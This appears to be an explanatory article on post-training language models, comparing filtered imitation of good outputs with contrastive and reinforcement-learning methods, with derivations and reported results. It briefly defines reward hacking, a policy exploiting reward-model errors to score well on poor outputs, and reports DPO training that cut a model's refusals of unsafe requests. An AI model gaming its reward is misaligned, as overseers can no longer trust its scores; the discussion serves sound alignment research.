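# When imitating filtered good outputs is enough, and when training also needs bad outputs to contrast with them

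## Two ways to learn from graded outputs

After pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict a large body of text, developers usually train it further on graded outputs. The model answers a prompt, a person or a program grades the answer, and the grade determines how the answer is used in training. Filtered imitation keeps the outputs with good grades and trains the model to reproduce them. Other methods, including contrastive training and most reinforcement learning, also use the bad outputs and make the model less likely to produce them. Researchers face the same choice in games and robotics, where the outputs are moves and motor commands.

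Filtered imitation needs fewer resources and is easier to get right than training that also uses bad outputs. Whether it is enough depends on what the collected outputs cover, how many flawed ones the grader accepts, and whether bad outputs contain information that no collection of good ones does.

### One prompt, eight answers

Suppose a model writes eight answers to an arithmetic word problem, each with some reasoning and a final number. A program compares the numbers with the known solution. Three match and five don't.

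Filtered imitation deletes the five wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the three correct ones, adjusting its parameters so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in those three becomes more likely at its position. The training set is the same whether the five wrong answers all contained the same mistake, such as not converting minutes to hours, or five unrelated ones. It would also be the same if the model had answered only three times and got everything right. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, making the three correct answers more likely does take probability from others, but nothing in the data identifies the conversion mistake as the one to make less likely.

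A contrastive method uses all eight answers. It might pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, giving fifteen pairs, and widen the gap in probability within each pair. Or it might compare each answer's score with the average of the eight, then raise the probability of answers above the average and lower the probability of the rest. Either way, if a mistake appears in five answers, training pushes it down five times.

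### Terms

A *policy* is the rule by which a model chooses outputs. It is written π(y|x), the probability of output y given input x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, and it fits language models if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model before the training step in question. Many methods penalize the policy for drifting from the reference model, and they usually measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

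*Behavior cloning* is supervised training that raises the likelihood of recorded actions or outputs. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers is behavior cloning. *Filtered imitation* is behavior cloning on only the outputs that scored well or that a program or person judged good.

A verifier or a reward model can grade outputs automatically. A *verifier* is a program that marks an output correct or incorrect, usually by its final answer, so it can accept faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. A *reward model* is a learned scorer that predicts how good an output is. Developers typically train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores are estimates, and a policy can learn to exploit their errors to get high scores for poor outputs, which is called reward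 hacking.

*Offline reinforcement learning* (offline RL) means learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, without collecting more. The alternative is to train on *on-policy data*, outputs sampled from the model as it is at that point in training. Learning from a fixed dataset depends heavily on *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the inputs and outputs that a good policy would meet or produce. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RAFT* that, in theory, a learned policy can compete with the best policy only if the dataset represents every combination of situation and action that the best policy might run into. This requirement is demanding because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

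The *advantage* of an action or step is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point. If correct answers in the example are graded 1 and incorrect ones 0, the average grade is 3/8, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.625 and an incorrect one −0.375.

### Methods that keep only the good outputs

Improving a policy and then imitating the improved version goes back at least to expert iteration (2017), in which a search procedure finds better moves than the policy would and the policy learns to copy them. *Decision Transformer* (2021), a paper on control tasks and video games, included top-percentage behavior cloning, which ranks recorded episodes by total reward and clones only the top X% of the data. Setting X to 100 gives plain behavior cloning. The paper used top-percentage cloning as a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because the only way to find the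 best X is to test the resulting policies.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to reasoning in language models. It had a model write out its reasoning for each question, kept the attempts that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated. When an attempt failed, it gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed.

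Three variants followed in 2023. In RAFT, the model writes K answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best one goes into the next round of fine-tuning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) got its name from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled up to 100 solutions per question in a single draw, dropped those with wrong answers or wrong calculations, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned once. ("Rejection sampling" is a term from statistics: to sample from a distribution one cannot reach directly, draw from an easier one and reject what does not fit. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, ranks the language-model version among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training.)

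ReST, by Gulcehre and colleagues, alternates between a Grow step and several Improve steps. The Grow step samples a new batch of outputs, and each Improve step fine-tunes on the outputs above a threshold that rises each time. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified this to a correct-or-incorrect filter and restarted from the base model in every round. They describe RFT as one round of the same procedure.

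Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no training, but it multiplies the computation for every reply by n. Best-of-n distillation avoids this by training the model to give such an answer in one draw. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the distribution the trained model should match. When any single answer is rare, best-of-n multiplies its probability by about n·pⁿ⁻¹, where p is the share of the model's own answers that score no better. With n = 8, a median answer becomes a sixteenth as likely and the very best answers about eight times as likely. The simplest way to approach that target is to fine-tune on the selected answers, which is filtered imitation. The full BOND method adds a term that can also make answers less likely, so it belongs partly to both families.

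### Methods that also push away from the bad ones

Unlikelihood training is perhaps the most direct of these. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. The method adds −log(1 − p) to the usual training loss for each unwanted token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This term shrinks as p falls. One version takes the unwanted tokens from the preceding text of a fixed corpus, while another has the model write a continuation and penalizes the phrases it repeats.

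Policy-gradient methods are older than filtered imitation. REINFORCE (1992) samples an output and changes its probability in proportion to its reward. If correct outputs earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, the incorrect outputs have no effect on the update, which is why Zelikman and colleagues could describe STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient. Practitioners normally subtract a *baseline* from the reward, typically the average reward, to make the updates less noisy. This also gives below-average outputs a negative weight, so training makes them less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017), for years the standard algorithm for training on human preferences, estimates the baseline with a second network and reuses each sample for several updates.

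Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and lets the group supply the baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

G is the number of outputs in the group, rᵢ is the reward of output i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of all G rewards. Aᵢ is the advantage, which applies to every token of output i. Training then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with a limit on how far one update should move the model, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct answer gets +1.29 and each incorrect one gets −0.77. If seven of the eight had been correct, the incorrect one would have got −2.65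 and each correct one only +0.38. The rarer outcome in a group therefore carries more weight per answer.

If all eight grades are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. So although GRPO can learn from failures, it learns nothing from a prompt on which the model always fails. It also skips prompts on which the model always succeeds, whereas filtered imitation would train on all eight outputs. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, notes that GRPO is therefore a data filter as well as a training objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, observes that GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt because the advantage only ranks an output against others for the same prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses the advantage formula, but takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier and drops the penalty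 for drifting from the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual goal of preference training, which is to maximize reward minus a KL penalty for leaving π_ref. The policy that achieves this has a known form: the reference probability times an exponential of the reward, rescaled to sum to one. They solved that relation for the reward, which comes out as a log-ratio between policy and reference plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Then they put it into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards. The prompt term cancels, and a loss remains that needs only the probabilities under the two models:

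L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the policy in training, π_ref is the frozen reference model, and E is the average over all pairs in the dataset. Logarithms are natural. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. β is a positive number from the KL penalty, and a larger β pulls the policy more strongly toward the reference model. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer's term rises relative to the rejected answer's, regardless of which term changes.

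### Negatives, freshness and the size of the graded unit

"RL" and "imitation" methods tend to differ in more than their use of bad outputs, so it can easily be a mistake to credit a difference in results to the bad outputs, as people often do. GRPO uses bad outputs, but it also draws new samples from the current policy at every step, whereas RFT as Yuan and colleagues ran it samples once, before training begins. If GRPO performs better, either property could be the reason. *DeepSeekMath* therefore included an online RFT, which filters fresh samples and never trains the model away from any output. Chaudhry ran a coarser version that resamples between rounds.

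A grade can apply to a whole answer or to each step. Grading the whole answer treats all of its tokens alike, so filtered imitation also trains the model to copy flawed steps in a solution that happened to succeed, and a contrastive method also makes the correct opening lines of a failed solution less likely. Grading each step is meant to separate the good steps from the bad. In the process version of GRPO, a reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it.

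*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts training methods by whether they sample on-policy, whether they reuse those samples for several updates, and whether they have a *negative gradient*, the part of an update that lowers the likelihood of a bad output. The table here is adapted from the paper's, but it shows what unit each method grades instead of whether the method reuses samples.

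| Method | Negative gradient | Fresh samples | Graded unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-percentage behavior cloning | No | No | Whole episode |
| RFT | No | No, one draw before training | Whole answer |
| STaR, RAFT, ReST | No | Yes, each round | Whole answer |
| Unlikelihood training, fixed text | Yes | No | Token |
| Unlikelihood training, own continuations | Yes | Yes | Token |
| DPO | Yes | No | Whole answer |
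| REINFORCE, PPO | Yes | Yes | Usually whole answer |
| GRPO, outcome version | Yes | Yes | Whole answer |
| GRPO, process version | Yes | Yes | Reasoning step |

The entries describe the standard form of each method. DPO, for instance, also has iterated versions that collect new pairs between rounds.

### Why the choice matters for alignment

Training on filtered outputs is ordinary supervised training, with few settings to tune and less risk of instability than PPO. It can also need less memory. PPO typically holds four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the network that estimates the baseline), while RAFT, as Dong et al. designed it, can load one at a time. Sampling is also separate from training, so a person can read the selected outputs before the model learns from them. Both Dong et al. and Gulcehre et al. consider this a safeguard against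 reward hacking, because if the reward model gives high scores to some trick, the trick should be visible in the selected data.

Filtering discards every record of what went wrong. Zelikman and colleagues faced this problem when designing STaR, because a loop that trains only on successes learns nothing from the problems it fails. They used hints to produce good examples for those problems, which the loop could then imitate, but the bad outputs themselves still went unused.

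Developers trying to remove an unwanted behavior often have many examples of it. Someone who wants a model to stop flattering its users may have thousands of flattering replies, but filtered imitation can only discard them. If the grading was accurate, the remaining replies will be free of flattery, but they will also have a certain length, tone and subject matter, and nothing in them indicates which of these features led to the good grade. Comparing two replies to the same prompt, one flattering and one not, at least narrows down the possible reasons.

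## How each kind of training moves probability between answers

In one common setting, discarding the bad outputs makes no difference to the average update, because a model that imitates its own correct answers moves in the same direction as a model trained with the simplest form of reinforcement learning. The two methods' updates differ when the data are old, there are too few samples or the model can't match its target exactly, and practical training usually involves at least one of these.

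### Where the two updates agree

Suppose a verifier grades each answer 1 or 0, and the answers come fresh from the current policy π. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected grade J, which for binary grades is just the success rate p. The gradient of J, meaning the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest, is

∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ], with y drawn from π

An incorrect answer has r = 0 and drops out. If the model draws N answers and N₊ of them are correct, the REINFORCE estimate of this gradient is

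(1/N) Σ ∇log π(y) = (N₊/N) × (1/N₊) Σ ∇log π(y), summing over the correct answers

The last part, the average over correct answers, is the filtered-imitation update. So the two updates point in the same direction and differ only by a factor equal to the observed success rate, which is 3/8 in the example with eight answers. A larger learning rate makes up the difference.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* because it has implications for deployed models. Users tend to post a model's good answers online, and developers train later models on text from the web. By the equivalence, this loop is reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody explicitly specified. The paper simulates the loop with a small Qwen model on 1,000 block-stacking puzzles. After five rounds of training on valid plans only, the model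 solved 154 puzzles, up from 52. Without the filter, it solved 79, even though the final round used 4,017 solutions instead of 356.

Subtracting a baseline b from every grade brings the incorrect answers back in, with weight −b. On fresh samples this doesn't change the expected update, because the average of ∇log π(y) under π is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. It does change the noise. If a problem has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 3/8 of the time, using the average grade as the baseline cuts the variance of a one-sample update by 84%. But if the model succeeds more than two-thirds of the time on the same problem, this baseline makes the updates noisier than having none. In this setting, negative examples can make learning steadier, but enough correct answers alone would move the model in the same direction.

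### What breaks the equality

The baseline argument holds only if the answers are sampled from the model being trained. If they come from an older policy μ, the average of ∇log π(y) is generally not zero, so the baseline affects the result of training as well as the noise in its gradients. The same happens when training runs for several epochs on one batch, because after the first step the answers come from a slightly older model. RFT samples its answers only once, so it matches REINFORCE only on its first step.

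Weighting the prompts differently also breaks the match. REINFORCE follows ∇p for each prompt. Imitation that keeps the same number of correct solutions for every prompt, so that easy problems don't dominate, follows ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the grades and so, for large groups, follows ∇p/√(p(1−p)). Relative to REINFORCE, equal-count imitation gives a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time 50 times as much weight as one that it solves half the time, provided sampling finds any correct answers to the harder prompt. GRPO gives the harder prompt about five times as much. Two methods can therefore differ on hard problems because of how they weight prompts, whether or not they use negative examples.

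When every sample for a prompt fails, the model learns nothing from that prompt under either filtered imitation or GRPO. A method with a separately learned baseline may still lower the probability of all the failed samples, but it has no successful sample to make more likely.

Developers often give the model a hint or the first lines of a solution. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows what happens if training then treats the guided answers as the model's own. The update behaves as if the reward for an answer y were r(y) × q(y)/π(y), where r(y) is the verifier's reward and q(y) and π(y) are the answer's probabilities with and without guidance. In the paper's example, guidance raises the probability of one correct answer from 1% to 10% and lowers that of another from 4% to 2%. The verifier gives both a reward of 1, but their effective rewards are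 10 and 0.5. In a simulation where guidance favored answers worth half a point, training settled on those answers and missed the ones worth a full point.

Multiplying each update by π(y)/q(y) removes the distortion but makes updates very noisy when q rarely produces an answer that π favors. The distortion can also be useful. When Kim and Barke used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on problems it rarely solved, the model collapsed onto the few successes it already had. Guided sampling, even without the correction, exposed the model to more varied successes and delayed or prevented the collapse. STaR's hints introduce a similar trade-off into filtered imitation, because the model learns from answers it would seldom have produced unaided.

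### Where filtered imitation ends up

Now let training run to convergence on an unlimited supply of correct answers from π_ref. The imitation loss is lowest when the policy matches the distribution of its training data, which here is the reference model conditioned on success:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)/p if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

This policy is always right. It makes every correct answer 1/p times as likely as before, so the odds between any two correct answers don't change. Its KL divergence from the reference model π_ref is log(1/p), the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. This is about 0.98 when p is 3/8 and 4.6 when p is 1/100.

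Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β has an optimum that approaches π* as β approaches zero. The optimum is π_ref × exp(r/β), rescaled, as in the derivation of DPO. If π_ref succeeds 3/8 of the time, the optimum succeeds 62% of the time at β = 1 and 98.9% at β = 0.2. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) analyze REINFORCE on data from an old policy, for a model that stores a separate logit (a score before normalization) for each answer. With binary rewards and a baseline of zero, the limit they derive is again the old policy conditioned on success.

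In this ideal case a contrastive method adds nothing, but the ideal is hard to reach. If the reference model gives the correct answer to a prompt once in 100,000 tries, π* gives that answer 100% probability, but a developer who draws 100 samples from the reference model will almost certainly never see it.

The result also assumes that the same answer always gets the same grade. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives a counterexample using a machine with two arms. The right arm always gives a reward of 1, and the left arm gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A reference policy pulls each arm equally often. Two-thirds of the successful pulls are on the right arm, so a policy that imitates them pulls right two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. The best policy always pulls right. Every failure in the data came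 from the left arm, but the filter removed them all. Repeatedly sampling from the new policy, filtering, and imitating eventually converges to always pulling right, because each round doubles the odds of the right arm.

For graded rewards, best-of-n sampling plays the part that conditioning on success plays for binary ones. Its KL cost is the average logarithm of BOND's multiplier over the selected answers. With s for the share of the model's answers that score no better, it comes to:

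KL = ∫₀¹ n sⁿ⁻¹ log(n sⁿ⁻¹) ds = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 8, this upper bound is 1.20. The true KL divergence is lower when answers tie or when a single answer is common. A hard filter that keeps only the top eighth of all answers has a KL divergence of log 8, or 2.08. Best-of-8 has a lower divergence because it sometimes returns an answer from outside the top eighth.

### Imitation as a lower bound on reward

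There is another way to connect imitation with reinforcement learning, and it shows how much imitation gives up along the way. Write u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The expected reward of the new policy is then an average over the reference model's answers:

J = E[ u(y) r(y) ], with y drawn from π_ref

For any positive number, u ≥ 1 + log u. Substituting this in gives, for binary rewards,

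J ≥ p × (average of log π(y) over the correct answers) + a constant

Maximizing the right-hand side is filtered imitation, so increasing the imitation objective raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The inequality has a long history in reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg apply it to fine-tuning language models, and Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) write out the success-rate factor in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

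The bound can be far below the true success rate. The two sides of u ≥ 1 + log u are equal only at u = 1, where the policy hasn't moved. At π*, every correct answer has u = 1/p and the true success rate is 100%, but the bound guarantees only p(1 + log(1/p)). That is 74% for a starting success rate of 3/8, and under 6% for a starting rate of 1%. The logarithm also penalizes a policy for leaving out correct answers that appear in the data, even if this doesn't lower its reward. A policy that gives the same correct answer every time earns full reward, but its imitation loss is infinite if the data contain a second correct answer to which it assigns zero probability.

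Qin and Springenberg's fix, importance-weighted fine-tuning, keeps the positive-only data but weights each example by q(y)/π_ref(y), where q is a slightly delayed copy of the policy in training. The bound tightens as q approaches the policy. On the two-armed machine, the first updates favor the right arm, which raises the weight on right-arm examples. Those examples then push the policy further toward the right arm, until it always pulls that arm. The same feedback can grow out of control when there are many possible answers, so the method clips or smooths the weights.

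The experimenters fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated reasoning examples written by a Gemini model. With their method, the model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point difference is three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on the easier MATH 500 they were about the same. The experimenters had no access to Gemini's probabilities, so they used the starting Qwen model as the reference, which departs from the method's derivation. In a simulated kitchen task for a robot arm, imitation weighted by quality scores reached 58.2, compared with 45.6 for plain filtered imitation, and adding importance weights raised the score to 61.8.

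*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar fix by rewriting the imitation gradient as a policy gradient. Each example then carries a weight of 1/π(y), so the answers least likely under the model get the largest updates. The paper's method cancels this weight by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's current probability. Trained this way on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, with no negative examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 31.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 15.9% before any fine-tuning. If such a simple reweighting can gain that much, some of the usual gap between imitation and reinforcement learning must come from how imitation weights its positive examples.

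But reweighting can make a model worse. Zhu and colleagues show that the reweighting method of Wu and colleagues has a tighter bound than plain imitation, but that it concentrates on examples the model already gives high probability and lets the model drift from its starting point. After training on 10,000 examples, the model's score on medical questions fell from 31.4% to 29.2%. Adding a small KL penalty toward the starting model raised the score to 42.0%. The penalty did not help ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 33.4% without it and 31.0% with it.

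### Covering the target or committing to part of it

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With a target distribution t, the *forward* KL is

KL(t‖π) = Σ t(y) log( t(y)/π(y) )

The *forward* KL, KL(t‖π), averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the policy rarely produces an answer that the target produces often. The *reverse* KL, KL(π‖t), averages over the policy's answers instead, and is large when the policy produces answers that the target hardly ever does. Imitation minimizes forward KL to the distribution of its training examples. KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL to the optimal policy for its objective, because reward minus penalty equals a constant minus β times that divergence.

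If the model can match the target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same policy. Models often can't, and then the choice of divergence matters. Suppose the target gives two good answers 49% each and a bad one 2%, but a limited model can only either spread probability evenly over all three or put 98% on one good answer and 1% on each of the others.

| Option | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
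| A third on each answer | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 98% on one good answer | 1.58 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is much lower for the even spread, which gives the bad answer a third of the time. Reverse KL is slightly lower for the concentrated option, which is nearly always right but almost never gives one of the good answers. This is why forward KL is usually called *mode-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. Tajwar and colleagues use the distinction to explain why on-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive methods can improve faster than imitation. These methods can concentrate probability on some of the good answers without having to raise all of them.

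### One step on three answers

In a small example, a model gives answer A a probability of 0.2, answer B 0.5 and answer C 0.3. A is good, B is bad, and nobody has sampled or graded C. The model has one logit per answer and converts the logits into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

Imitating A with a small step size η changes the three logits by η × (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). Penalizing B changes them by η × (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). Doing both, which is what a contrast between A and B amounts to, changes them by η × (1, −1, 0). To first order, each answer's probability then changes by that probability times the difference between its own logit change and the average logit change:

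| Update | A (good) | B (bad) | C (ungraded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate A | +0.196η | −0.160η | −0.036η |
| Penalize B | +0.064η | −0.190η | +0.126η |
| Contrast A with B | +0.26η | −0.35η | +0.09η |

Contrast raises A a third faster than imitation and lowers B, the mistake, more than twice as fast. Part of the difference comes from step size, since contrast moves the logits about 40% further. At equal step length, contrast raises A slightly less than imitation (0.184 against 0.198) but still lowers B about 1.5 times as fast. The negative example therefore speeds up training mainly by lowering B, which matters most when the mistake is common. Imitation lowers B only because raising A takes probability from the other answers, so it lowers C too.

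C gains probability in both updates that penalize B. When only B is penalized, C gains twice as much as A because C started out more likely. If that penalty keeps being applied at full strength, C's lead over A widens at every step until C has almost all the probability. This is good only if C is a good answer, and the data contain no information about C. With the contrast, A's logit keeps rising relative to C's, so in this simple model A eventually becomes the most likely answer. Fresh sampling gives further protection against a bad C, because the model starts producing C as it becomes more likely, and the grader can then judge it.

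### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

In the three-answer model, contrast can't lower A because each logit changes independently. But in a language model, the logits share parameters. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and computes each possible next token's logit by multiplying the embedding with that token's vector. Changing the embedding therefore changes every token's logit.

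Suppose the vectors of three tokens lie on a single scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the embedding along the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is the direction of "Yes". The scores of "Never" and "No" both fall, "Never" by twice as much, so the gap between them widens as intended, but the probability goes to "Yes".

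In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect *likelihood displacement*, in which contrastive training lowers the probability of the preferred output too, and that probability moves to outputs outside the data. This can happen under DPO because its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred outputs. Other researchers, including Tajwar and colleagues, had already seen the preferred answer's probability fall during preference training, and had attributed it to limited model capacity, long answers or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed these possible causes by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, where the model had to agree or disagree with a statement.

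The preferred token lost at least 0.21 of probability in every configuration. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained. The shift is sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front.

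Contrastive training can move probability from the preferred answers to harmful ones. One experiment used it to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Instead, the model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a test set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because the preferred refusals lost probability to answers that complied.

The risk is greatest when the two answers in a pair are similar from the model's point of view. To measure this, add up the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each answer, calling the sums H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one. The paper's score is

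CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

A higher value means a more similar pair and a greater risk of displacement. Dropping the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than the more common remedy of adding an imitation term on the preferred answer, although that term also reduces displacement in theory. This suggests that near-identical answers with one crucial difference may not be the most informative pairs for contrastive training, even though they isolate the difference for a human reader. An update from such a pair may mostly cancel what the two answers share and move probability to other answers.

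### Bad examples from an older model

A bad answer in a fixed dataset can keep affecting training long after the model has stopped producing it, because it still appears in the data as often as before. With fresh samples, it appears only as often as the model produces it, so training pushes against it less as it becomes rarer. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the objective's term for a bad answer, −log π(y), has no upper limit. Training can therefore always improve the objective by making the bad answer less likely, which drives the logits toward minus infinity and damages the model. Imitation on old data stays stable because the term for a good answer, log π(y), can't exceed zero.

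One experiment trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems, with rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline and no KL penalty. With REINFORCE on stored answers, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs didn't contain an answer in the required form. PPO stayed stable but made little progress, because an example stops affecting the update once its probability has moved more than about 20% in the direction the reward favors. DPO did better than either.

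Arnal and colleagues found that on old data the collapse depends on the baseline. In their analysis, a baseline below the old policy's average reward gives a policy that is at least as good as the old one and still spreads probability over many answers. When the baseline equals the average, the updates to the logits sum to zero and nothing counteracts them, so each logit keeps changing at a constant rate and the answer whose logit rises fastest ends up with all the probability. For binary rewards, that is the old policy's most common correct answer, and the other correct answers disappear. Because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, this loss of variety ruins its accuracy, though it might be tolerable on one isolated problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, refreshing the sampling model only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the average reward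 as baseline collapsed, while runs with the baseline 0.1 lower remained stable.

With three correct answers in eight and a baseline of 3/8, the positive weights sum to 1.875 and the negative weights to −1.875. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes these totals to 2.175 and −1.375. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives these weights for binary rewards in general. Because the change adds 0.1 to every answer's weight, good or bad, it amounts to adding an imitation term on everything the old policy produced, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows. Lowering the baseline therefore moves training part of the way back toward imitation. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets this term as a constraint that keeps the policy within the coverage of its data.

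In a separate test on seven mathematics benchmarks, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that lowering the baseline raised the average score to 48.4, from 46.4 with GRPO. But the lower baseline did worse than GRPO on all three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions, including 14.2 against 18.5 on AIME 2025, so the extra stability may lower scores on hard problems. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in asynchronous training, where sampling and updating run in parallel. Even when the weights are nominally balanced, positive and negative answers can enter the loss at different scales, so they no longer offset each other.

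Tapered REINFORCE, a method from Le Roux and colleagues, shrinks the update for an incorrect answer as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Correct answers get the full imitation update whatever their current probability. An incorrect answer's update is multiplied by π(y)/μ(y), the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled, capped at 1. If the answer has become a tenth as likely, its update is scaled to a tenth. This taper gives the objective an upper limit again. The method outperformed REINFORCE, PPO and DPO on the same stored data. It also clearly beat training on the positives alone, mainly by reducing the number of problems for which the model found few or no correct solutions.

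Le Roux and colleagues got their best results when positives made up only 10–20% of the effective weight in training. This seems to contradict the advice to favor positives on old data, probably because Arnal and colleagues left the negative updates at full strength and could limit the harm only by using fewer of them. If each negative update shrinks as the model becomes less likely to give that answer, a training set can include many more negatives. In their most extreme version, Le Roux and colleagues kept just one correct answer per problem and filled the rest of the batch with incorrect ones. This reached 79.6% on the grade-school problems, against 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on the harder competition problems, when the model had so few correct answers that it needed every one.

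## What offline reinforcement learning theory proves about imitation and rewards

Theorists of offline RL have studied how much reward a policy loses by learning from a fixed dataset, and whether using the recorded rewards reduces that loss compared with plain imitation. The answer is fairly clear for small problems. No method reliably beats imitation when a near-perfect policy produced the data. As the data get worse, imitation can quickly start to do worse than methods that use the rewards, and filtering the data only sometimes prevents this.

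Most of the proofs concern problems with few enough states (situations) to list in a table. The same long text rarely appears twice, so the numerical bounds don't carry over to language models, but many of the reasons behind the bounds do.

### Coverage, horizon and loss

In each state s, the policy chooses an action a, receives a reward and moves to another state. An episode's *return* is the sum of its rewards, and J(π) is the average return of policy π. Some papers shrink later rewards by a factor γ per step, and then the *horizon* H is 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99, H is 100. In other papers, H is the number of steps in an episode. The *suboptimality* of a learned policy is how far its average return falls below that of the best policy π*, averaged over the datasets the learner might have received.

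The *concentrability coefficient* C* measures coverage. Let d*(s,a) be the share of its steps that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s,a) the share of the dataset that this pair makes up. C* is the smallest number for which

d*(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C* for every s and a

If the best policy produced the data, C* is 1. If the best policy spends 2% of its steps on a move that makes up 0.5% of the data, C* is at least 4, and if the data lack that move altogether, C* is infinite. Bad moves raise C* only by reducing the share of good ones, so a dataset of half expert play and half random play has a C* of at most 2.

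### Pessimism about rare actions

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses C* to place datasets on a scale from pure expert data to data that cover everything. Its simplest case is a slot machine with several arms and a fixed record of past pulls. One arm always pays 1/2, and each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise.

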